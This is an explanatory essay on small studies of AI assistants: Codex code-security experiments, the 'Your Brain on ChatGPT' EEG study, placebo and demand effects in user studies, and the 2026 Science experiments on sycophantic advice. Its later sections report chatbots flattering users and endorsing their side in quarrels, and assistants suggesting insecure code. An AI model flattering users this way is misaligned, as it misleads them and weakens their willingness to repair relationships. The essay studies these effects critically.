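In 2022, two teams asked whether programmers write less secure code with an AI assistant. Both used versions of Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI that is now obsolete, so their findings should not guide decisions about current assistants. But they are a good example of how two small studies can seem to contradict each other.

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, analysed the work of 47 people, most of them students and 15% professionals. The researchers gave 33 participants an AI assistant and the other 14 none, but everyone could search the web. Participants had up to two hours for six short tasks, one of which the researchers dropped after the study because its wording was too vague. Two raters then judged whether each answer was secure.

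| Task | Language | Secure with AI | Secure without AI | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | Python | 21% | 43% | −22 (−48 to 5) |
| Sign a message | Python | 3% | 21% | −18 (−45 to 0) |
| Restrict access to one folder | Python | 12% | 29% | −16 (−44 to 6) |
| Add a record to a database | JavaScript | 36% | 50% | −14 (−41 to 15) |
| Turn a number into text | C | 21% | 14% | +7 (−21 to 26) |

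The assisted group did worse on four of the five tasks. The abstract describes that group's code as "significantly less secure", but the statistics are less clear. When Perry and colleagues pooled all five tasks and adjusted for experience, the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with the assistant, with a confidence interval from 0.28 to 1.02 times the odds without it (p = 0.056). This interval is probably too narrow, because its width is about what one would get by treating all 235 answers as independent, although each person supplied five of them.

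In the regressions for single tasks, the difference between the groups never met the threshold that Perry and colleagues set to allow for multiple tests. Some of their simpler tests gave p-values below 0.05, but on very small counts. The result for signing a message (p = 0.039) compares 1 secure answer out of 33 with 3 out of 14. They used a chi-squared test, which is unreliable with such small numbers. Fisher's exact test, the usual alternative, gives p = 0.07.

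With groups of 33 and 14, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect is about d = 0.9. If half the unassisted programmers write secure code for some task, the assistant would have to cut that share to about 11% for a study of this size to reliably detect the difference. An even split would have given slightly more power, but the researchers wanted more people in the assisted group to see how they used the tool.

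In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) gave students one larger project. The students had two weeks to write 11 functions on their own computers for a shopping-list program in C, a language in which mistakes in managing memory easily become security holes. Of the 105 people who signed up, 58 submitted code for analysis, 29 with an assistant and 29 without. Three researchers spent 66 person-hours reading the submissions, without knowing which group each came from, and counted the security bugs.

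Sandoval and colleagues' main result is that assisted programmers produced severe bugs at a rate "no greater than 10% more" than unassisted programmers. This comes from a non-inferiority test, the half of equivalence testing that checks only for harm. They chose 10% because medical trials often use it, and they note that software security has no agreed figure. The test gave p = 0.04 for functions that compiled and p = 0.06 for functions that also passed basic checks, so only the first result is significant at the 5% level.

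The 10% is therefore a limit the researchers picked in advance. Their estimates favoured the assisted group, with up to 22% fewer severe bugs per line. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) nevertheless reports that assistance "causes only 10% more security bugs", as if the researchers had measured that increase.

The result also depends on whether bugs are counted per line or per function. The assisted students wrote more code, averaging 281 lines against 248, and longer code lowers the number of bugs per line even if the program is no safer. The assisted group averaged 2.21 severe bugs per compiling function, slightly more than the unassisted group's 2.09. Bugs per function seems the fairer measure when everyone has the same functions to write, but the assisted students also completed more of them, so the two averages cover different mixes of easy and hard work.

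An estimate of 22% fewer bugs with a p-value of 0.06 implies a confidence interval from roughly 60% fewer to 20% more. The study could reliably detect a change in the bug rate only if it exceeded 50%, or about d = 0.74.

The data from the two studies hardly conflict, although the abstracts seem to. Perry and colleagues set only one task in C, and it was the only task on which their assisted group did not do worse. Their pooled interval just reaches "no effect", while the interval from *Lost at C* is compatible with a modest harm. The outcomes also differ, since Perry and colleagues judged whole answers as secure or not and *Lost at C* counted bugs per line. Codex may have done real damage in Python and JavaScript and none in C, or it may have done a little damage in all three languages, and neither study was large enough to tell which.

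Repeating either experiment with Codex would have little practical value now. A 2023 replication described in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* found that the share of insecure code suggestions had fallen from 36.5% to 27.3%, but it tested only the suggestions. People can reject a bad suggestion or spoil a good one, so the replication does not show how secure their final code would be.

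### ChatGPT and essay writing

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, reported that people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed weaker brain connectivity and remembered less of what they had written. They called the supposed long-term harm "cognitive debt". They randomly assigned 54 participants from universities around Boston to write with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, 18 in each group. Each person wrote three essays in separate sessions, with 20 minutes for each, while wearing a cap of electrodes that recorded the brain's electrical activity (an electroencephalogram, or EEG).

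After each essay, an interviewer asked participants to quote a sentence from it. The number who quoted correctly was as follows:

| Session | ChatGPT | Search engine | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 18 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| 2 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| 3 | 12 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

In the first session, the gap in recall between participants using ChatGPT and those using no tools was 89 percentage points (interval 61 to 97), too large for the small sample to explain. By the third session it had shrunk to 22 points (interval −5 to 46). Kosmyna and colleagues had expected the answers to change, because participants now knew the question was coming. Most ChatGPT users could evidently remember a sentence when they had a reason to, so the first result probably reflects attention more than loss of ability.

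The published statistics for this question can be reproduced from the counts, but not those for a related question, whether participants had trouble quoting at all in the first session. There the paper reports an F statistic of 79.98, while its counts give about 26. The difference between groups is still highly significant, but an error that large in such a simple calculation is a reason to check the more complicated ones.

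The EEG analysis is more complicated. It measures connectivity, a statistical estimate of how strongly the signal at one electrode influences the signal at another. The 32 electrodes form 992 ordered pairs, and the researchers examined several frequency bands. If the groups did not differ, testing every pair in one band at the 5% threshold would still produce about 50 "significant" connections.

Kosmyna and colleagues used a standard correction when "multiple comparisons were involved". Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on Your Brain on ChatGPT*, object that Kosmyna and colleagues do not make clear where they applied it or how strictly. They also point out that a "significant connection" was one that was stronger in one group than in another, so counting such connections does not measure how active anyone's brain was. By their count, the ChatGPT group had more of these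 connections in the beta band than the group without tools. Even where connectivity really was lower, the cause could be a different writing strategy or weaker motivation.

They also criticise the behavioural results. Reciting one sentence is a poor test of learning, and the paper does not report how well people summarised their arguments, though the interviewers asked them to. The search-engine group also used an outside tool, but its members quoted about as accurately as people without one. This fits poorly with the idea that handing work to a tool creates a debt in proportion to the help received.

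With 18 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences between two groups of about d = 0.9 or larger. Stanković and colleagues calculate that it needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect with 95% power. The conventional 80% would still require about 100. The small sample is a strong objection to the subtler EEG and language findings, but no objection to the quoting result in the first session.

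The claim of a lasting debt depends mostly on an optional fourth session, which 18 people chose to attend. Those who had used ChatGPT swapped conditions with those who had written without tools. If they split evenly, each group had nine people, too few to reliably detect a difference between the groups smaller than about d = 1.3. Participants wrote on topics they had already covered, and nobody repeated a topic under the same condition, so the study cannot separate the effect of switching from the effect of familiarity.

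The fourth-session results also fit a more ordinary explanation, that the former ChatGPT users had missed three rounds of practice. According to the paper's summary, they had lower connectivity than the no-tools group at its peak, but higher than that group in its first session. If three sessions with ChatGPT had weakened their ability to write alone, one might expect them to start below people who were new to the task, although the familiar topics may have helped them.

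Some press coverage claimed much more than the study measured. *Your brain and ChatGPT*, an article on a weather news site, said the study showed that early and constant use of ChatGPT "can atrophy core reasoning skills". The researchers did not test reasoning before and after, so they could not have observed it decline. But the preprint's wording encouraged this kind of reading. Its abstract refers to "a likely decrease in learning skills" and reports that ChatGPT users did worse at the "neural, linguistic, scoring" levels. Yet according to its summary of results, both the human teachers and an AI judge gave the former ChatGPT users high marks in the fourth session.

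The project's website, also called *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, makes more cautious claims. It describes the study as preliminary and replaces the "likely decrease" with a need to explore "any potential changes in learning skills". It also states that the sample was small and came from one area, and that the results may not apply to other tasks. These caveats address part of the later criticism, but not the questions about multiple testing.

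Not all papers that cite the study report its sample sizes. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports 54 participants in the main study and 18 in the last session. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) describes cognitive debt as "demonstrated experimentally in AI-assisted writing" and gives no numbers.

### What small studies do well

Small studies are often the best way to find out how something goes wrong, because researchers can watch each participant closely. Among 24 people, a problem that affects one user in five has a 99.5% chance of appearing at least once, while one that affects one user in a hundred has only a 21% chance. Small studies are therefore better for discovering common failures than for ruling out rare ones.

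Perry and colleagues watched screen recordings of their participants and saw specific, fixable failures. When asked to sign a message, the assistant often used software libraries whose documentation warns that they are insecure, and many participants accepted the result once it ran. One participant received encryption code that created an authentication tag, which protects a message against tampering, but never returned it. The participant assumed the tag was unnecessary and submitted the code. A developer can act on these observations, for instance by showing a library's warning next to the suggested code, without knowing exactly how much less secure the average program becomes.

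Sandoval and colleagues could trace bugs to their source because they logged the assistant's suggestions and saved a copy of each student's code every minute. They followed one dangerous memory error through the work of 24 assisted students. In 17 cases it first appeared in a suggestion. In most of the others, the student made the mistake first and the assistant then suggested it elsewhere in the code.

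In the debugging experiment, close observation helped explain the gap in performance. Students included misconceptions in their questions about equally often with both chatbots and followed the advice about equally often, but the chatbots' replies differed. Students spent about 47% of their time acting on bad advice with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% with the other. A sample of 24 cannot prove that students behaved the same way in both conditions, but a larger study could test this pattern. The pattern also suggests that a fix should target how a chatbot responds to a mistaken premise, since few students noticed the problem themselves. When interviewers asked them to compare the chatbots, only 7 of the 24 described a difference related to sycophancy.

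A small sample is also enough when the effect is very large, as with the ChatGPT users who could not quote their own essays. A larger study would have narrowed the interval of 61 to 97 points, but hardly any decision would depend on where in that range the effect falls.

Researchers can learn more from a small sample by measuring the same people repeatedly. Each of the 24 students in Bo and colleagues' experiment used both chatbots, which made it about as precise as a between-groups experiment with 65 people. Repeated sessions can also show how an effect changes. If Kosmyna and colleagues had tested 540 people once, they would have measured the quoting problem very precisely but missed that most of it disappeared by the second essay.

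## What participants do because they are in a study

More participants would have narrowed the intervals in all four of those experiments, but a study of 10,000 people can suffer from demand effects as easily as a study of 24. These effects arise because participants know they are in a study. They wonder what it is about, and some adjust their answers to what they think the researchers expect.

The idea comes from the psychologist Martin Orne, who noticed that volunteers would complete boring and even unpleasant tasks because an experimenter asked them to. Corneille and Lush, in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, describe his 1962 explanation that most volunteers want to be "good subjects" who help science, so they look for hints about what the experimenter hopes to show. Orne called these hints demand characteristics, "the totality of cues which convey an experimental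 hypothesis to the subject". They include campus gossip, the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. Orne wrote that "even the dullest college student is aware that some change is expected" when people take the same test before and after a treatment.

Orne also applied the idea to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which volunteers followed orders to give a stranger what appeared to be electric shocks. Orne suggested that the volunteers had perhaps seen through the deception and looked anguished because the role called for it, which infuriated Milgram.

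### From a cue to a changed answer

Corneille and Lush break the process into steps. A participant picks up cues and guesses the hypothesis, rightly or wrongly. The participant then wants either to go along with the guess or to resist it, and finds a way to do so.

Participants who guess what a study is about may change their answers, and this demand effect can exaggerate a harm or hide one. For example, a woman might tell a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend, hear it praise her wisdom three times in a row, and guess that the study is about flattery. She may then report feeling surer that she was right because she wants to help the researchers, or less sure because she dislikes being manipulated. Another participant may decide that the study is about politeness and rate the chatbot's manners generously.

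Participants who change their answers because they are in a study are not necessarily lying. Corneille and Lush distinguish between faking a response, imagining oneself into it, and producing a real experience without noticing that one is doing so. They cite an old experiment in which people tasted distilled water and had to say whether it contained salt. In follow-up interviews, about 30% said they would testify at a murder trial that they had tasted salt, although there was none. Asking people to answer honestly will not remove this kind of effect.

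### Demand, placebo and the AI's own words

Suppose people who used a flattering chatbot report feeling more certain that they were right in a quarrel. The praise may have persuaded them, which is the harm the researchers are looking for. They may instead have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, which is called a demand effect. Or they may have felt wiser because they expected good advice from an AI, whatever it said. This is a placebo effect of AI, a change in performance or ratings caused by believing that an AI is helping.

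A company would want to treat demand effects and placebo effects differently, because a demand effect mostly disappears outside the study, while a placebo effect may well continue, since customers also believe the AI is helping them. Retraining the model to flatter less would not remove the placebo effect.

Random assignment does not separate them. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, set out the problem as a sum, which for the chatbot study is

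observed difference = true effect + demand effect in the flattered group − demand effect in the other group

If both groups shift their answers equally, the last two terms cancel and the estimate is sound. They don't cancel when the treatment itself changes what participants guess about the study, and a chatbot that gushes gives a much stronger hint than one that doesn't. Placebo effects likewise cancel only if both groups expect the same amount from their chatbot.

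Medical researchers control for participants' expectations by giving the comparison group an identical-looking pill. That is harder in HCI, where people can often tell a new system from the old one. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, searched a major library of computing papers and found only 27 that dealt with placebos in user studies, four of which used a placebo as a control.

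### Experiments in which the AI did nothing

Kosch and colleagues then tested the placebo effect directly. In their first experiment, 255 of the 369 people recruited unscrambled 20 words. The researchers told some of them that an AI would adjust the difficulty by reading their stress levels through a webcam, others that the difficulty would depend on their errors, and the rest that nothing would adjust it. In fact, everybody got the same puzzles in random order.

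People with the supposed error-based system expected to do better than the group with no system, and afterwards they still rated their performance higher. The webcam story had no significant effect on either rating. Participants solved 71% of the puzzles with the error-based system, 68% with the webcam and 71% with no system, with no significant differences.

In the second experiment, 75 people did 40 puzzles with the webcam AI supposedly on and 40 with it off. This time the webcam story led people to expect better results with the AI (24.4 puzzles solved, against 21.1 without it), and they still rated it favourably after using it. But they solved 61.2% of the puzzles with it and 60.8% without it. The 95% interval for that difference, calculated from the published test statistic, runs from about −5 to 6 percentage points. The expected gain was about 8 points, so the data rule out a placebo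 effect that large, but not a smaller one.

Participants who expected more from the AI also tended to do better with it (a correlation of 0.28), which Kosch and colleagues take as partial support for an effect on performance. The support is weak because participants stated their expectations before each round, so they had already seen how the first round went when they stated their expectations for the second. Someone who was improving with practice could reasonably expect more and then perform better.

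It is also unclear how much of the change in ratings was a placebo effect and how much was demand. Kosch and colleagues excluded anyone who failed a short quiz about the study's stated purpose and the supposed systems, so everyone in the analysis had just shown that they understood the cover story. When participants have learned that an AI will optimise their performance and are then asked whether they expect to do better, the answer is fairly obvious, and they may give it because they believe it or to be polite.

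Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, came closer to separating the two by telling some people that the AI was bad. They attached electrodes to 64 participants and flashed letters at them for a twentieth of a second, 400 times in all. Participants had to pick which of two similar letters they had seen. In half the trials an AI was supposedly adjusting the pace to their stress, but there was again no AI. The researchers told 31 people that the system had improved earlier users' performance, and the other 33 that it was unreliable and had worsened performance and raised stress.

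Both groups expected to do better with the AI on, and did somewhat better. Kloft and colleagues fitted a standard model of quick decisions, in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough to choose. They found that people gathered evidence faster when they thought the AI was active. In an online study with 95 people, a negative description of the AI again did not lower expectations.

This counts against the simplest demand explanation. If participants had just been trying to please the researchers, those told that the AI was harmful should have done worse with it, and they did not. But participants act on their own guess about the hypothesis, and the description was only one cue. Each person worked with the AI on and with it off, and was asked beforehand how far they agreed that they would do better with it. Many may have concluded, despite the warnings, that the researchers were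 testing a helpful system. People may also try harder when they think a machine is monitoring their stress, whether or not they expect it to help. A better test would add a condition in which participants are told that the electrodes only record.

The finding that descriptions made no difference also comes from small groups. By the formula given earlier, comparing 31 people with 33 can reliably detect only a difference of about d = 0.7 or larger. The online study added evidence about expectations but not about performance. Kloft and colleagues have shown fairly convincingly that people expect an AI to help even after a warning, but it is much less certain whether that belief makes them faster.

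*Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (Iarygina, Hornbæk and Mottelson, 2024) did find an effect on performance, in a typing experiment. Participants who were led to believe that they were evaluating a keyboard based on research typed better and rated the keyboard more highly. Researchers often leave demand uncontrolled in computer experiments because they assume that it mainly affects subjective answers, and this result is evidence against that assumption. It does not necessarily conflict with the puzzle experiments, because most people can type faster if they try, while trying harder may not help much with an anagram.

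Iarygina, Hornbæk and Mottelson's second experiment concerned the virtual-reality illusion that a computer-generated body is one's own. They ran it as a thought experiment whose design gave away the hypothesis. Participants gave the answers the hypothesis predicted without experiencing the illusion. When people can give the expected questionnaire answers without having the experience, those answers are poor evidence that it occurred.

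A better comparison condition does not always help. In the rubber hand illusion, a researcher strokes a fake hand and the participant's hidden real hand at the same time, and many people report that the fake hand feels like theirs. The usual control is to stroke the two hands out of time. In *Hypothesis awareness confounds asynchronous control conditions in indirect measures*, Lush, Seth and Dienes (2021) argue that this control fails because participants can tell what the researchers expect. A study that compares an obviously flattering chatbot with an obviously blunt one has the same weakness.

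Labels can matter even when the AI is real. *The AI behind the curtain* (Collins, 2026) describes an experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak in which people received messages labelled as coming from a human or an AI, regardless of who had written them. People felt less heard when the label said AI. So expectations about AI are not always favourable, and they may differ between solving puzzles and receiving sympathy.

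### What happens when researchers reveal the hypothesis

Researchers can measure demand effects by telling participants the hypothesis and seeing how much their behaviour changes. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth did this with about 19,000 online participants and eleven standard tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger. In the weak cue, the researchers wrote that they expected people who saw these instructions to give, invest or work more (or less) than they normally would. In the strong cue, they wrote that participants would "do us a favor" by doing so.

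People who got the upward cue and people who got the downward one differed on average by 0.13 standard deviations when the cues were weak and 0.6 when they were strong. The response to weak cues was often indistinguishable from zero. In a follow-up that gave people the same task twice, the second time with a strong cue, about 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not move and 5% moved in the opposite direction.

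Other large online experiments have found even less effect. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,254 people in total. One used a money-sharing game, one a moral dilemma and one an exercise meant to change attitudes towards a group. Telling people the hypothesis changed what they believed the study was about, which shows they had taken it in, but it did not detectably change their behaviour, judgements or attitudes.

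The political scientists Mummolo and Peterson had earlier reached a similar conclusion from survey experiments with more than 12,000 respondents, on subjects such as free speech, partisan news and racial bias in hiring.

These results rule out large effects better than small ones. If Woodley and colleagues' three experiments were the same size, each had about 375 people per group and could reliably detect a shift of d = 0.2. The 0.13 for weak cues is the difference between responses cued upward and responses cued downward. The shift from no cue to one cue would be about half that, and these experiments would probably have missed it.

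Broader evidence is less reassuring. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 estimates from 52 studies that told participants a hypothesis. On average, participants' responses shifted towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.31. The effect expected in a new study ranged much more widely, from 0.89 towards the hypothesis to 0.46 away from it. The average is as large as the harm from flattery in the earlier worked example, but ordinary studies only hint at their hypotheses, so their demand effects should usually be smaller.

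Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tested how much an "ill-intentioned" researcher could distort a study's results by using strong cues to push one group's responses up and the other's down. They ran the test in a laboratory and on two online platforms, Prolific and MTurk. The cues never eliminated or reversed a real difference between conditions, but in the larger online samples they produced some false positives where the true difference was zero.

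A larger sample reduces random error but not the bias from demand effects, so that bias is more likely to produce a significant result. Suppose flattery has no effect, but demand effects create a spurious difference of d = 0.1. A study with 25 people per group would produce a significant result about 6% of the time, barely above the 5% expected by chance. With 1,000 per group, it would do so about 61% of the time.

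*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), concludes that demand effects are probably limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them. That seems right for short online tasks. It is too easy to dismiss an unwelcome result as a probable demand effect, so a critic should be able to say what participants would have guessed the researchers wanted and why they would have acted on that guess.

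### Where demand is likely to be stronger

The reassuring experiments differ considerably from a study in which someone spends an hour with a chatbot in a researcher's office. The World Bank blog post *More experimenter demand effects* points out that the stakes in de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth's tasks were trivial, such as splitting one dollar, and that the tasks were done online. Participants therefore never met the researchers whose hypothesis they might have confirmed.

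Meeting the researcher in person can change how participants behave. Corneille and Lush describe a study by Doyen and colleagues on whether cues about old age make people walk more slowly. Participants walked more slowly when the experimenter expected them to, and faster when the experimenter expected that. In Sierra Leone, the presence of a white foreigner changed how much people gave away in a money-sharing game. A student who tries out a chatbot in front of the person who built it may feel that she is doing someone a favour, even if nobody asks for one. The strong cues above show how much more people respond to a request for a favour than to a prediction. Still, a laboratory does not guarantee a big effect, since Winichakul and colleagues' laboratory participants responded as little as the online ones.

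The puzzle experiments suggest that being in a study affects self-reports more than performance, because moving a slider takes no effort. A within-groups design adds to the risk because every participant sees the conditions being compared. That may partly explain why the webcam story worked only in Kosch and colleagues' second experiment, which used this design, though the design also gave it more statistical power. Attention checks don't protect against this. In a sample representative of the US population, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth found that attentive people responded more strongly to the cues, presumably because they had read them.

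### Protecting a sycophancy study

The first protection is to hide the contrast between the chatbots from participants. Each participant should use only one chatbot, and both groups should read the same neutral description of it. The recruitment notice should mention advice or problem-solving, but not flattery. Staff who deal with participants should not know which chatbot each person has. The flattering chatbot should be about as flattering as a real product, since an exaggerated version would reveal the purpose of the study and provide little evidence about the product. Giving each participant only one chatbot means that the study needs more participants.

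Lying about a study's purpose, as opposed to hiding it, causes its own problems. Collins notes that experimental economists effectively ban deception, partly because people who suspect it change their behaviour and partly because those who learn of it afterwards become suspicious of other researchers' studies. HCI has no such norm, and its researchers often present prewritten answers as an AI's or exaggerate the AI's accuracy. Researchers studying sycophancy have little excuse for this, since they can instruct a real model to flatter.

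Next, researchers should find out what participants guessed. An open question at the end ("What do you think this study was about?") is better than nothing, but people are reluctant to admit that they knew. In the experiment reported in *The good-subject effect* (2008), Nichols and Maner told participants the hypothesis at the start. Participants tended to confirm it, yet in the interview afterwards none admitted having heard it. A more pointed question can put the idea into people's heads. An analysis described in APS Observer's *Does Psychology Need More Effective Suspicion Probes?* found questions about what participants suspected after only 31 of 348 experimental manipulations, and nobody had systematically checked that the questions work.

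Few of the students in Bo and colleagues' debugging experiment mentioned sycophancy when they compared the two chatbots. This is mildly reassuring about demand effects, though the students may have noticed more than they said. Excluding participants who guess a study's purpose would undo the random assignment, because people are more likely to guess "flattery" after being flattered. The exclusions would remove more people, and probably more perceptive ones, from the flattered group than from the other.

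A better check is to show people outside the experiment the instructions and sample conversations from each condition, and ask them to predict how participants will answer. Reader (2022), in *What Do Participants Expect to Experience in the Rubber Hand Illusion?*, studied expectations about that illusion. If outsiders predict that flattered participants will report more certainty, and their estimate of the increase is close to the actual one, then demand could explain the result. This does not prove that it did, because people would also predict from common sense that flattery works.

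Measuring outcomes that take effort or have consequences also helps. Whether somebody sends the friend an apology is more informative than a rating of how willing they feel to apologise. The typing experiment shows that demand can affect behaviour too, but most people want to look competent, so few will debug a program badly to please a researcher. Demand is therefore a weak explanation for the performance gap in Bo and colleagues' experiment, but a more plausible one for their students' confidence ratings.

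Where doubt remains, researchers can use de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth's method to put bounds on the answer. They deliberately push participants in both directions, assuming that an explicit push is stronger than any hints already in the study. The steps for a sycophancy study are as follows.

1. Split the flattered group in two. Tell one half that you expect people who see these instructions to feel surer than they normally would, and the other half that you expect them to feel less sure.
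2. Do the same with the group that has the plainer chatbot.
3. For the lower bound, take the flattered people whom you pushed down and subtract the average of the plain-chatbot people whom you pushed up.
4. For the upper bound, take the flattered people whom you pushed up and subtract the average of the plain-chatbot people whom you pushed down.

In the original demonstration, people pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, either for a fixed payment or for an extra cent per 100 points. With weak cues, the effect of the extra pay lay between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations. With strong cues it lay between 0.23 and 1.21. Even the wider range excludes zero, so demand cannot explain why people worked harder for money. (The weak range is a little flattering. Unpaid people pressed slightly more after the downward cue than after the upward one, so the researchers averaged the two.)

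The distance between the bounds equals the sum of the two groups' responses to the cues. Suppose flattery has a small estimated harmful effect, d = 0.2, midway between the bounds, and both groups respond to cues as strongly as people did on average across the eleven tasks. Weak cues then give bounds of 0.07 and 0.33, which are both above zero and so still indicate some harm. Strong cues give bounds of −0.4 and 0.8, which leave open whether flattery does any harm. With an estimated effect of 0.7, the bounds would stay above zero under both kinds of cue, running from 0.1 to 1.3 under strong cues.

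The weak bounds therefore hold only if weak cues are at least as strong as the hints participants get from the study itself. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth think this is true of most studies. They compared the effects of their cues with those in five experiments on sharing money, which had varied participants' anonymity or whether a foreigner was present. Those changes reduced giving by about 21% on average, compared with 17% for the weak cues and 42% for the strong ones. The comparison is rough, because anonymity can affect generosity for reasons unrelated to demand, but it suggests that the hints in a face-to-face study can match an explicit weak cue. For a chatbot study run in person, the strong bounds are probably worth reporting too.

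These bounds also leave out sampling error. With 25 people per group, the ordinary confidence interval is already very wide, and splitting the groups would widen it. A team with so few participants would do better to repeat the key question at the end of the session with a cue attached. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth found that this gave similar results to splitting the groups and needed far fewer people.

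Readers can check most of this only if the paper prints what participants saw and heard. Klein and Doyen, in *Low Hopes, High Expectations*, examined experiments in two leading psychology journals and found that these details were usually sparse or missing. Before acting on a study, a company should ask for the recruitment notice, the full instructions and a few conversations from each condition, then have somebody who knows nothing about the project guess the hypothesis from them.

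### Participants who let an AI answer

Much of the reassuring evidence on demand effects comes from online panels. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth collected their data in 2016 and 2017, when a person had to read and answer the questions. An online participant can now paste a question into a chatbot, or let an AI agent complete the whole session. In a sycophancy study, the responses to flattery would then come from a chatbot.

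When participants have an AI answer for them, its answers can shrink or inflate the measured effect. If 20% of the answers come from an AI that responds the same way in both conditions, a true effect of 0.2 shrinks to about 0.16, and the study needs roughly 610 people per group instead of 392. An AI could also infer the hypothesis from the instructions and write what a flattered person might be expected to write, which would inflate the effect much as an unusually obliging human participant would. Participants can most easily use an AI to write accounts of feelings and opinions, which are also common outcomes in research on chatbots and personal advice.

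Excluding participants suspected of letting an AI take over has the same drawback as excluding those who guessed the hypothesis, because more participants may hand over to an AI when the chatbot being studied is tedious. A team could instead repeat part of the study in a supervised room and see whether the effect is similar. The participants there would be human, but they might want to please the researcher sitting nearby.

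## The Science experiments on sycophantic advice

In March 2026 *Science* published three experiments on sycophantic advice with 2,405 participants in total, about a hundred times as many as in Bo and colleagues' debugging study. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared people whose AI adviser took their side in a quarrel with people whose adviser did not. The first group were more certain that they were right and less willing to make peace. With this many participants, chance explains very little of the difference. How far to trust the result depends more on what the second group's adviser was like and what the ratings measured.

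### Four stories and a live chat

Two of the experiments used vignettes, short stories in which participants had to imagine themselves. The researchers adapted four posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In one story, a man announces his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law had a miscarriage. In another, a teenager tells her mother, at the birthday dinner her mother is giving her, that it was her aunt who raised her.

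Each participant read one story and one AI-written reply, which told the person in the story that they were in the right or in the wrong. Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict and rated how right their behaviour had been on a scale from 1 to 7. They used the same scale to answer whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The researchers combined these last three answers into a score for willingness to repair the relationship.

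The first vignette experiment had 804 participants and also varied whether the replies sounded warm and chatty or machine-like. The second had 801 participants. The researchers told some of them that a person had written the reply and the others that an AI had, although an AI had written every reply.

The preprint version, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), describes how the researchers made the replies. They looked for posts where the top-voted comment blamed the poster but GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, took the poster's side. They used GPT-4o's answer as the sycophantic reply. For the other reply, they had GPT-4o rewrite its answer to reach the opposite verdict, using the top comment's arguments but keeping the style of the original answer.

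In the third experiment, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their past with one of two versions of GPT-4o, in a live chat of eight exchanges. The sycophantic version had hidden instructions to regard the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other version had instructions to regard them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both were told to be polite and empathic, and not to suggest an apology or any other step unless the user asked about it.

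Participants in the live chat had to have experienced something "very similar" to one of four everyday conflicts, such as leaving a sibling out of a party or going to an ex's art show without telling a partner. Of the 1,713 people recruited, 881 did not qualify. This screening happened before anyone used a chatbot, so it does not bias the comparison, but it does limit who the results apply to. The researchers chose mild disputes in which reasonable people could side with either party, both to avoid causing distress and because people might change their minds about them. A chatbot may have less influence on someone who is certain who was at fault.

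### Smaller effects in the more realistic study

The differences below compare the sycophantic condition with the other one, and the percentages are as published. The last column, which is not in the paper, is an estimate calculated by dividing each difference by the standard deviation implied by its confidence interval.

| Outcome and experiment | Difference in points (95% interval) | Percentage change | Approximate d |
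|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right, first vignette study | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +62% | 1.26 |
| Belief in being right, second vignette study | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +43% | 0.91 |
| Belief in being right, live chat | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | +25% | 0.63 |
| Willingness to repair, first vignette study | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −28% | −0.85 |
| Willingness to repair, second vignette study | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −21% | −0.63 |
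| Willingness to repair, live chat | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) | −10% | −0.26 |

(The point differences for the first vignette study apply to people who read the machine-like replies. Over both tones the differences were 2.04 and 1.45 points, and the 62% and 28% come from those.)

On both outcomes, the effect in the live chat was less than half as large as in the first vignette study, and the intervals do not overlap. This makes sense, because people discussing their own quarrel know the other person and already have an opinion, while people imagining themselves in a stranger's quarrel know only the story and the reply. The live chat is much closer to what users do, so a company should start from the live chat figures, a d of about 0.6 for belief in being right and 0.26 for willingness to repair.

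The percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on how the researchers numbered the answers. If the scale had run from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the same live-chat answers would have shown an increase in belief in being right of about 34% instead of 25%. The averages are more informative. The preprint's regressions imply that belief in being right averaged about 4.1 with the disapproving chatbot and 5.1 with the sycophantic one, while willingness to repair averaged about 4.7 and 4.2, respectively. Even people the chatbot supported throughout were, on average, slightly above the midpoint of 4 on making amends.

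Press coverage did not always emphasise the live results. The key points in The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describe the "real-world impact" as a reduction of "up to 28%" in willingness to apologise or resolve a conflict. That figure comes from people imagining themselves in a story, and the figure for real conflicts was 10%. The article's main text gives the full range. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* called the results "striking" but gave no effect sizes for the experiments.

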